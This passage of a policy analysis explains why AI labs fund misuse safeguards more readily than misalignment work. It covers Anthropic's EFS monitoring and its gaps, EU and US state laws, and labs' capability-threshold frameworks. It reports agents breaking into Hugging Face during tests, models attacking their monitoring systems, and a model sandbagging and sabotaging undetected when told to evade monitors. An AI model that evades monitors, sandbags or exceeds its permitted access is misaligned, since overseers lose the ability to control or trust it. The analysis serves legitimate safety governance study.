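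The insurer's security team can collect the case from its storage or have it sent to the system that handles its other security alerts. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the conversations. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi), the insurer's staff review the flagged conversations and report back within seven calendar days. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a real operation against about 50 organisations, in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If the insurer's team used all seven days, a thief running such an operation could have most of a week to continue, unless Anthropic acted on the alert alone.

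It's also unclear how much the insurer's staff can see. Exame reports that the records are stored in a protected form that the customer's own team can't read directly. This fits Abdullahi's account if the insurer keeps separate logs and looks up the flagged conversations there. A customer without good logs would then learn that something was wrong but have little to investigate.

EFS does not cover all business use of Claude. Its exclusions include uploaded files, batch job results, sessions of Anthropic's managed agents, and workspaces set up for American health-privacy rules, though Anthropic may monitor some of this material in other ways. The gap for managed agents matters most, because an agent that works for hours can do more damage than a chatbot that answers one question.

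The design has other likely blind spots:

- An attacker who uses stolen accounts at three companies leaves a third of the evidence in each company's storage. Anthropic can compare the three alerts, but not the conversations behind them.
- If the attacker works for the customer, the alert goes to his employer. An honest employer will investigate him, but a company that was itself planning the attack would have every reason to call the alert a false positive.
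- Anthropic said in June that retained data let it research jailbreaks. Under EFS, its staff can't read the conversations or use them to train better classifiers.

These weaknesses are tolerable when the customer is a well-run bank but serious when it is a front company, so EFS depends heavily on Anthropic choosing the right customers for it.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS. Customers pay their cloud provider for storage, which Turow expects to be an "immaterial" addition to their bills, and use their own staff to handle the alerts. At 15 minutes each, 20 alerts a day would take an analyst five hours. In that sense, business customers help pay for a misuse safeguard, though largely because they don't want Anthropic's staff to read their data.

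OpenAI has a similar arrangement. According to its developer documentation, customers who combine zero retention with Private Safety Processing must also provide storage they control, and OpenAI reserves the right to make some models ineligible for zero retention. A business that dislikes Anthropic's terms may therefore find much the same at OpenAI.

### Would a buyer pay more for a safer model?

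Anthropic published more than a dozen statements from customers and partners when it announced EFS. Most concern who holds the data and the keys, and none mentions attacks on outsiders. The statements are weak evidence of what customers value, because Anthropic chose them for an announcement about data. The clearest support for safeguards came later from Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, quoted by Pogorelec. He said that keeping control of data without giving up the safety of the most advanced models was critical to wider adoption by security-sensitive organisations. Cisco sells security products, so it may care more about this than most buyers.

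Analysts focused more on price and privacy. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* (Constellation Research) calls these the big win for customers in the September release, ahead of the improvements in coding and office work that Anthropic had promoted. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) lists lower costs for some users, adjusted safety interventions and new privacy controls in the same release, and suggests that a more intelligent model is no longer enough. Neither article measures what buyers chose.

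Microsoft's decision is better evidence because the company gave up some capability. It limited its employees' use of the most powerful model that Anthropic had made widely available, so capability did not outweigh everything else. But Microsoft was trying to protect its own data when it objected to a measure meant to protect strangers.

A cleaner test would offer businesses two models with the same abilities, price and privacy terms, one of them much harder for criminals to jailbreak. Many buyers would probably choose the safer one, but it is doubtful that they would pay 5% more for it, since most of the benefit would go to other people.

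Insurers could give companies a financial reason to ask for models with stronger safeguards by charging them less if they use one, and an insurer would lose money if it misjudged the risk. But a liability policy covers harm that the policyholder may have to pay for, such as an attack that an employee launches from the company's account, so it gives the company no reason to care about a criminal who buys his own subscription.

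## What do laws and regulators ask labs to show?

The main laws on advanced AI cover both misuse and loss of control, the regulators' term for AI systems acting outside the control of the people responsible for them. In three American states, the laws are in some ways stricter about a model's misbehaviour than about a user's. But companies comply mostly by handing over documents, and regulators can check a claim about a classifier more easily than one about a model's goals. Governments also know much more about weapons and cyberattacks than about deceptive software. Regulation therefore probably favours misuse work, though not because of how the laws are worded.

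### The European Union

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* has applied since August 2025 to companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread widely. These companies must test their models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. The article does not mention misuse or loss of control.

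The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company can follow the code to demonstrate compliance, or it can satisfy the European Commission some other way. Every company following the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible causes.

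For each of the four, a company must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on what the model can do. The company may also consider what the model tends to do, but it doesn't have to. Suppose a lab sets one tier at "can break into a well-defended network" and another at "can copy itself to an outside server". Both satisfy the rule. The first gives a fair idea of the danger from misuse, because there are always people who would like to break into networks. The second is much less informative about loss of control, which also depends on whether the model would ever try to copy itself. A lab can therefore meet this requirement for loss of control without measuring the model's tendencies, which are what make misalignment hard to study.

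The lab must still estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but it can use a word such as "moderate" as its estimate. Labs can therefore meet this duty for loss of control, for which nobody has a reliable probability. However, two labs could write "moderate" about very different models.

The code's requirements for safeguards fit misuse better. Safeguards must be robust enough under adversarial pressure, and the code gives jailbreaking as one of two examples of that pressure. It suggests filtering requests and answers, training a model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users, all of which labs already do. Defences against a model that undermines its own safeguards come at the end of the list, under "other emerging safety mitigations".

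Other parts of the code do push labs towards misalignment work. Its definition of an insider threat includes an AI model that smuggles itself out of the company, and its possible sources of risk include a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Labs must normally give independent evaluators access to a model's written reasoning, if there is any, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code also lists model organisms of misalignment as an example of an evaluation method. Delaney and colleagues found no commercial or regulatory incentive for that research in 2024, so the code gives labs a small new reason to do it, although they can still choose other methods from the same list.

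Before releasing a model, the company sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, give the relevant test results, and compare the risks with and without safeguards. Anthropic's classifier team could fill in much of that comparison from its published attack success rates. A team that trains models not to deceive people could also report deception rates with and without its training, but the rate with training would be hard to interpret because the model might behave differently when it detects a test. The code partly covers this problem by requiring companies to describe the limits of their safeguards, and it gives the example of training that makes later bad behaviour harder to identify.

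The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, there is a 95% chance that five samples will show no misbehaviour (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must include any run that materially shaped its understanding of the risk. The regulator will therefore see rare misbehaviour mainly if the company has already found it and judged it important.

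Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, a fine based on its 2026 revenue could reach $1 billion or more. A fine that large is enough to matter in the budget rule even if it is unlikely.

A separate EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers the kind of misuse that Grok made notorious, which is unusually easy to demonstrate. Regulators can check compliance the way reporters checked Grok, by asking a tool for a picture and seeing what it produces. Violations carry the AI Act's top penalty, which is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices.

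### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its duty to publish a safety framework starts a year later. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

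Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes the three definitions of catastrophic risk as virtually identical. The text of California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits the term to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have contributed to the harm in one of these ways:

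- It gave expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human supervision.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

Only the help with weapons is plainly about misuse. Suppose a gang asks a chatbot to write ransomware and then runs the attack itself. The attack probably falls outside the definition, however many hospitals it hits, because people supervised it throughout. If the gang instead gives an AI agent a list of hospitals and leaves it to run unsupervised, the attack may count. It would also count if the agent attacked the hospitals on its own initiative.

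The laws also exclude information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere. This is a rough test of uplift, and it spares labs from liability when a model repeats a textbook. Together with the high threshold for harm, it leaves out nearly all the misuse that labs deal with every day, including romance scams and Grok's sexualised images. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have qualified either, since ChatGPT didn't help to make such a weapon or act by itself.

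The reporting rules focus even more on misalignment. A developer must report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state. One of these is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report this even if nobody has been hurt. These provisions contain no matching duty for misuse, so a company that discovers a universal jailbreak for weapons questions doesn't have to report it under them unless harm follows.

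The duty begins only when the company learns of the deception, so it may be a weaker incentive to work on misalignment than it looks. In California the company then has 15 days to report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives it 72 hours from when it determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred, and Illinois' deadline is similar. A lab that monitors its models closely will therefore have more to report, just as OpenAI's monitoring gave the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs something to sue over. The laws partly offset this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The developers' published frameworks must also cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight during that use.

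The fines are small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which came to about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. California can fine a lab up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine it up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's fines alone would justify a $10 million safeguard only if a lab expected it to prevent at least ten maximum penalties a year. The June export-control order against Fable 5 threatened revenue far more than anything in these laws.

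The laws can still influence budgets in other ways. A large developer violates them if it breaks its own published framework or makes a materially misleading claim about following it. Few companies want to be accused of lying about safety, although only the state attorney general can bring these cases.

A federal standard could replace some of these duties. California and New York may let labs comply with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state rules. Illinois may do the same only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. California's law also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

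| Rule | Misuse | Loss of control | Evidence a company can hand over | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not named, but tests must include attacks on the model | Not named | Test records and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15M, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Assess and limit help with weapons and cyberattacks; safeguards must resist jailbreaks | Assess and limit it, using measurable tiers | Framework; Model Report with test results and samples | None of its own, but Article 55 still applies |
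| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan against expert-level help with weapons | The plan must also cover models that evade control; report dangerous deception of the developer | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | $1M per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1M, then $3M per later violation |
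| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1M, then $3M per later violation |
| EU ban on intimate imagery | Bans AI-generated intimate imagery | Nothing | Tests showing that a tool refuses | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35M, whichever is higher |

The state laws cover cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits without supervision. These can be misuse or misalignment, depending on whether a person told the model to commit them.

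### What an auditor could check

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of what the developer published and any other materials it reasonably needs. It reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

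Suppose a lab's framework makes two promises. The first is that its classifiers will let through no more than 5% of a fixed set of 2,000 attacks. An auditor runs the set, sees 140 attacks succeed, and reports a rate of 7%. The lab has broken its promise, and any competent auditor would reach the same conclusion.

The second promise is that the lab will not release a model with dangerous hidden goals. The auditor can check that the lab ran its tests, that somebody read the transcripts, and that a senior manager approved the release. But if the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, the paperwork would look the same as for a model with no hidden goals, and the auditor would find the lab compliant in both cases.

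Checking the paperwork is still useful. An auditor might discover that a lab skipped its sabotage tests to meet a launch date, or released a model before anyone had read the results. Some work on misalignment is also as easy to audit as a classifier. If a lab promises to log every action its AI agents take on internal systems and to review the suspicious ones, an auditor can check whether a sample of actions appears in the logs. This monitoring limits the damage from a misaligned model even if nobody knows the model's goals. The rules therefore probably make monitoring easier to fund than research into a model's goals, even though both are misalignment work.

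The laws may even discourage labs from making clear promises about their models' goals. A lab that breaks its own framework violates the law, so it has a legal reason to promise to "conduct and consider" tests for deception, which it can always do, rather than promise a result it can't guarantee. Lawyers will also want to soften promises about misuse, but a lab can commit to a figure for its misuse safeguards that it knows it can meet. It may want to do so because outside red-teamers can confirm the figure.

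This difference is one of degree. An attack success rate depends on which attacks are tested, so a lab that chose easy ones could pass every year. Misuse safeguards are convenient to regulate because the regulator and the lab can agree on whether the lab met its target, even if the target turns out to be a poor one.

### Governments as testers

Governments can test safeguards themselves instead of relying on a company's documents. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, signed testing agreements with AI companies in May 2026. Its researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute both tested Fable 5's safeguards.

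Much of what these bodies need for misuse testing existed before chatbots did. States have employed chemists and biologists for decades to understand how an enemy might build a weapon, and some of them know which steps amateurs usually fail at. They can compare a model's answer with secret material that an AI company may not be allowed to hold. The European code allows for this by listing "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its test methods, which are substitute questions for when the real ones are secret. In cybersecurity, governments already pay people to break into networks and judge how serious a flaw is.

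No comparable profession exists for detecting an AI system's hidden goals. The field is young, and many of the people who know most about it work at the labs a government would be testing.

The choice of agencies to receive reports under the state laws also reflects the threats governments are used to handling. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services. Illinois' go to its attorney general and to an agency that combines emergency management with homeland security. The emergency agencies plan for chemical releases and attacks on infrastructure. A report that a model lied to its developer about disabling a monitor would be unfamiliar to them, and it isn't obvious what they should do with it. New York instead created an office within its financial regulator, through which it can make detailed rules. The state can hire people for the new problem there, but it will still have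 to find them.

NIST's draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), also focuses on misuse. It recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, and delay release until they can manage it. The guidance is voluntary and does not cover a model's own aims.

Government testers have also looked for misalignment. The UK institute, for example, tested for sabotage and found none. Finding sabotage would have been as clear a result as finding a universal jailbreak. But officials learn less from finding no sabotage than from a long, failed search for jailbreaks, which at least gives them a rough estimate of the effort a criminal would need.

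Security expertise can also help with part of the loss-of-control problem. A model that tries to escape from a lab's servers has to get past the same access controls and monitoring as a human intruder. A penetration tester can test those defenses without any theory of the model's goals. Governments may therefore be able to check whether labs can contain a misaligned model long before they can check claims that a model is aligned.

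Even a clear finding about misuse doesn't guarantee a sensible response. In the Fable 5 dispute, officials could check whether the jailbreak worked, but they couldn't learn from that how much it mattered.

### Did companies get rules they could already meet?

Critics can object that this reverses cause and effect. On this view, misuse safeguards suit regulators because companies were already doing this work and so pressed for laws that would count it as compliance.

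The laws partly support the objection. California's legislature declared that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and New York's used almost the same words. So in both states, a large lab's central duty is to write down and follow a framework it already had.

The rules also became weaker before they were enacted. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary, described an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also omits independent audits and protections for whistleblowers. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not. The Center for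 AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to a bill the governor had vetoed the year before.

Early drafts of the European code listed infringements of fundamental rights as a systemic risk, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The final list of four systemic risks leaves them out, though companies must still consider them when they look for risks beyond those four. This change reduced the pressure on labs to address harms from ordinary use, such as discrimination.

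None of this shows who weakened the rules or why. Legislators may have feared another veto. They may also have doubted that there were enough qualified auditors, the reason the California analysis gave for waiting until 2030. Showing that companies were responsible would require evidence of what they asked for and whether they got it.

There are also signs that companies did not simply write the rules themselves. In a statement on the EU AI Act website, the chairs who led the drafting of the European safety chapter describe themselves as independent experts appointed by the Commission. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the code goes beyond what companies were already doing, for example by requiring them to assess a wider range of risks. Illinois required audits after New York had dropped them. One change to California's earlier draft broadened the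 law by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

The best evidence against the objection is that loss of control remains in the European code and all three state laws. If companies had wanted rules they could satisfy with misuse work alone, this would have been the obvious part to remove. But it may have survived because it demands little of them. New York cut its fines, and both states dropped audits. Without strong enforcement, a lab can meet much of this duty by describing its procedures. The objection therefore seems weak as an explanation of which dangers the laws cover, though it more plausibly explains why they require so little proof.

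A separate bill in Illinois would go further in the companies' favour. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which a state senator introduced in February, would free a developer from liability for critical harms caused by its model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements would also be enough. In the budget rule, such a law would lower L for both misuse and misalignment, because the published documents would protect a lab that was careless but not reckless from lawsuits even if its safeguards had failed.

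## Why do capability thresholds direct money to misuse work?

When a company sets a capability threshold, it describes a dangerous ability in advance and states what protection it will have in place before releasing a model with that ability. Once a model reaches the threshold, the team building the protection has a deadline and a specification, and everyone who wants to sell the model needs that team to succeed. Misuse teams benefit most because most of the thresholds that can delay a release concern weapons or cyberattacks. Companies' threshold frameworks also mention misalignment, but a model's abilities are much easier to test than its tendencies, and nobody agrees on which safeguard against misalignment would be enough.

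### How a threshold becomes a budget line

Anthropic published the first capability-threshold framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's whole process.

OpenAI first chooses which abilities to track. An ability qualifies only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Measurable" means that OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the danger. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In April 2025, three groups of abilities qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research.

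Each group has two thresholds: "High" for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and "Critical" for models that create a danger with no real precedent. In biology, for example, a High model could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat, while a Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

OpenAI then tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker may get around refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. If the group concludes that the model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. For each plausible route to severe harm, staff must name a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and the result it has to achieve. The group recommends whether to go ahead, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The person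 who makes that decision is also responsible for funding any extra work on safeguards, and so can pay for whatever is delaying the launch.

Suppose a new model would earn $10M a day in profit (an invented figure), but its launch is held up for three weeks by an unfinished classifier. The delay costs the company $210M in lost or postponed profit. If the safeguards team can finish a week sooner by spending $5M on contractors and computing power, the company avoids $70M of that cost. A group studying why models deceive people can't make a similar offer, because no launch depends on its results. The threshold has raised R in the budget rule for the classifier project, although the dangers of misuse and deception haven't changed.

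Which work gets this advantage also depends on whether the danger can be measured. OpenAI puts abilities that it can't yet test rigorously, or that mainly threaten its other safeguards, into "research categories". These include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and undermining its own safeguards. OpenAI promises to study these abilities but sets no High or Critical level for them. They affect a launch mainly when a model is already rated High in another category.

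The thresholds don't help fund work on most misuse either. Romance scams and Grok's sexualised images fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. In 2025, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion because it didn't fit that definition, leaving it to usage rules and abuse investigations. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, since the framework's previous version had a Critical level for models that could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. Because the definition changed, a team working on political manipulation could no longer use a threshold to claim time in the launch schedule.

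### GPT-5.3-Codex and half of a requirement

In November 2025, OpenAI predicted that its models would soon reach its High capability threshold in cybersecurity. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High. The prediction gave its safeguards staff about three months' notice.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests behind the decision: professional-level hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and complete attacks on a simulated network. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one. The new model passed all three, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It matched its predecessor on the puzzles and scored 90% on the web applications, up from 87%, a difference of about one challenge in 34. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out.

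The security company Irregular also tested the model, which completed none of the scenarios in a harder set. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High rating as a "conservative deployment posture". OpenAI therefore paid for the safeguards before anyone had shown that the danger was real. It is hard to get a company to do that without a rule agreed in advance.

The safeguards listed in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* are all aimed at people who might misuse the model. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials, and ran classifiers to detect suspicious cyber activity. Requests that look risky go to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI also used trusted access for advanced work.

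The framework also lists misalignment safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said a High cyber rating requires these safeguards only "in conjunction with" an ability to act autonomously over long periods.

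The Midas Project seems to have the better argument about the text. The framework uses "in conjunction with" when describing the risk, but the list of safeguards next to that description requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" without any condition about autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any tracked category. However, the list covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, so releasing the model to customers without these safeguards would not by itself break the rule.

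The same rating therefore led to finished misuse safeguards but an argument about whether misalignment safeguards were necessary. The misalignment requirement was not as clear as the misuse requirement, and it applied to work inside the company rather than to a launch that customers were waiting for.

In July 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put its internal misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every training or test run in which models used tools. If both statements are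 right, customers were using a better-protected system than the company's own researchers were. A framework that requires most safeguards for release but not for testing would tend to produce that result.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, isolated its test environments further and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

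On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The misuse safeguards included better refusal training, closer monitoring of high-risk accounts and limiting Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group.

This time the classification also led OpenAI to fund work on misalignment. OpenAI wrote that Astra could cause severe harm either by helping an attacker or by acting without authorisation, and that it had to address both risks. Astra and similar models had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them internally. Detectors that monitor a model's internal activity pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that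 the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

In August, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Anthropic's latest misuse classifiers add about 1% to the cost of answering requests. The comparison is loose because the two systems do different jobs, but it shows that a threshold can get even expensive misalignment work funded.

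However, it is unclear how much of this was due to the threshold. OpenAI cited both Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for the changes, and the two came within weeks of each other. A company whose agents had just attacked an outside business might have paid for better monitoring under any framework. Astra is therefore weaker evidence for the effect of thresholds than GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated before any such incident.

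### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. These levels resemble OpenAI's High and Critical in biology.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the safeguard that corresponds most closely to CB-1. They became required in May 2025, before Anthropic used the CB labels. The company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model under ASL-3, a stricter set of security and deployment measures that included the classifiers.

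A classifier for known weapons has a fairly clear target. Experts can list the agents and the steps for making them, and red-teamers can check whether the model still helps with those steps. No such list exists for a novel weapon. To make one, a skilled biologist would often need the same knowledge that other biologists use to study how a virus spreads. A classifier broad enough to stop the first biologist would block many of the others, and red-teamers would struggle to tell whether it worked. Vetting users is probably a better approach to CB-2, but it requires the company to judge scientists' intentions, and the criteria for that are harder to specify than a list of forbidden topics. So even within misuse work, thresholds direct money most effectively to dangers that people already understand.

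Anthropic's framework can also lead to work that isn't tied to a threshold. One goal in the company's published Frontier Safety Roadmap was an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had finished the report, and the 30-day retention rule followed in June.

### Three companies' frameworks

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes what companies' safety frameworks have in common in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features include conditions for halting development and a commitment not to underestimate a model's abilities in testing. For misalignment, the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely heavily on measuring a model's abilities, but they differ in what they require afterwards.

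OpenAI's framework lists these safeguards for each High rating:

| High rating in | Security against intruders and theft | Misuse safeguards | Misalignment safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Before release | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Before release | For large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | None listed | None listed |

The last row is surprising because a High rating in self-improvement requires only stronger security, so the money goes mainly to a team that keeps intruders out. One might expect the rating to require misalignment safeguards, since having such a model would be like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The model would work on the company's own systems all day, perhaps including the code that trains its successors. For a Critical rating in any of the three groups, OpenAI promised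 in 2025 to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Misalignment has no row of its own, but OpenAI covers loss of control in a separate governance framework on how it complies with the law.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy treated AI research differently. If a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic would have to strengthen security and write a case identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic therefore had to schedule time for misalignment work, but the staff had to deliver a written argument, with no pass-or-fail test. The current policy, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around the Roadmap and published Risk Reports, some of which outside reviewers examine.

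The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels for help with weapons, for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation, a kind of danger that OpenAI had stopped tracking. It also sets levels for automating AI research. At those levels, the company reviews the case for safety before large-scale internal use as well as before release. The company calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. It looks for reasoning abilities that would let a model undermine human control, and suggests monitoring the model's written reasoning as a first defence. It leaves the question of how to handle models that could evade this monitoring to further research.

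### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All three companies use a model's capabilities to decide when they need to worry. Like the tiers in the EU's code of practice, this approach suits misuse better than misalignment, because the risk from a misaligned model also depends on its tendency to use its capabilities to cause harm.

OpenAI's figures suggest that a model's tendency to cause harm can vary independently of its ability. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company built a test in which a model gets a very hard hacking task and can either work on it or attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra is the better hacker and has the higher rating, so it is more dangerous in a criminal's hands, but Sol is more dangerous to leave unsupervised if these results reflect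 how the two models behave elsewhere.

That "if" is the main difficulty. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sandbag without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions, and its other tests suggest Astra breaks rules less often than Sol. Still, the zero could mean either that Astra is well behaved or that it detected the trap, and the capability threshold can't distinguish between the two.

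Suppose a company set a threshold for an agent's tendency to misbehave, such as a limit of one attempted break-in per million tasks. To be 95% confident that an agent met this limit, the company would need about three million realistic tests without a single attempt. An agent that was exactly at the limit and did 10 million tasks a day would still average ten attempts a day. Testing for ability is much easier, because one successful break-in proves that the model can do it.

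Misalignment can also make capability tests unreliable. The tests depend on the model trying, and a model that sandbags (deliberately underperforms) on a biology test could avoid a High rating it should receive. OpenAI's framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

Even if everyone agreed that a model had crossed a misalignment threshold, they might disagree about what to do next. OpenAI's framework lists five claims that could justify going ahead. One is that the model can't carry out the harm autonomously, which will stop being true as models improve. Two others are that the model has good values and that it follows instructions. The evidence for good values would include a lack of "significant evidence" of unexpected failures, but a lab could meet that standard by not looking hard for failures.

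The remaining two claims, that people and other AI systems oversee the model effectively and that it can't reach anything important, are much easier to test. Red-teamers can train a hostile agent and see whether the monitors catch it. Tendency then matters less, because the company assumes the worst about the model and tests only whether it could succeed. This approach is probably the best way to fit misalignment into a capability threshold, but, like the audits in Illinois, it favours monitoring and containment over research into making models honest.

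OpenAI's leaders want to build on this approach. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November they proposed that labs show they have adequate safeguards before building more powerful models, and that the first threshold focus on whether a lab can reliably monitor its model. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is a poor common measure so far. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures. The emphasis on monitoring is more promising because labs would have to show that they can see what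 a model is doing before making it more capable.

### Companies grade themselves

A threshold gives the safeguards team leverage only if the company can't easily change it. At OpenAI, the leaders who want to launch a model also appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group, usually to one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies write the standards they are judged by, and that these standards are largely inadequate.

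The teams that run the tests may also be at risk of being disbanded. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Some outside checks make it harder for the companies to hide a bad test result, but the companies still set the thresholds. OpenAI's framework provides for independent testing of abilities and safeguards, although OpenAI decides when a model needs it. Since April 2026, the trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request external review of the company's Risk Reports and approve its choice of reviewers.

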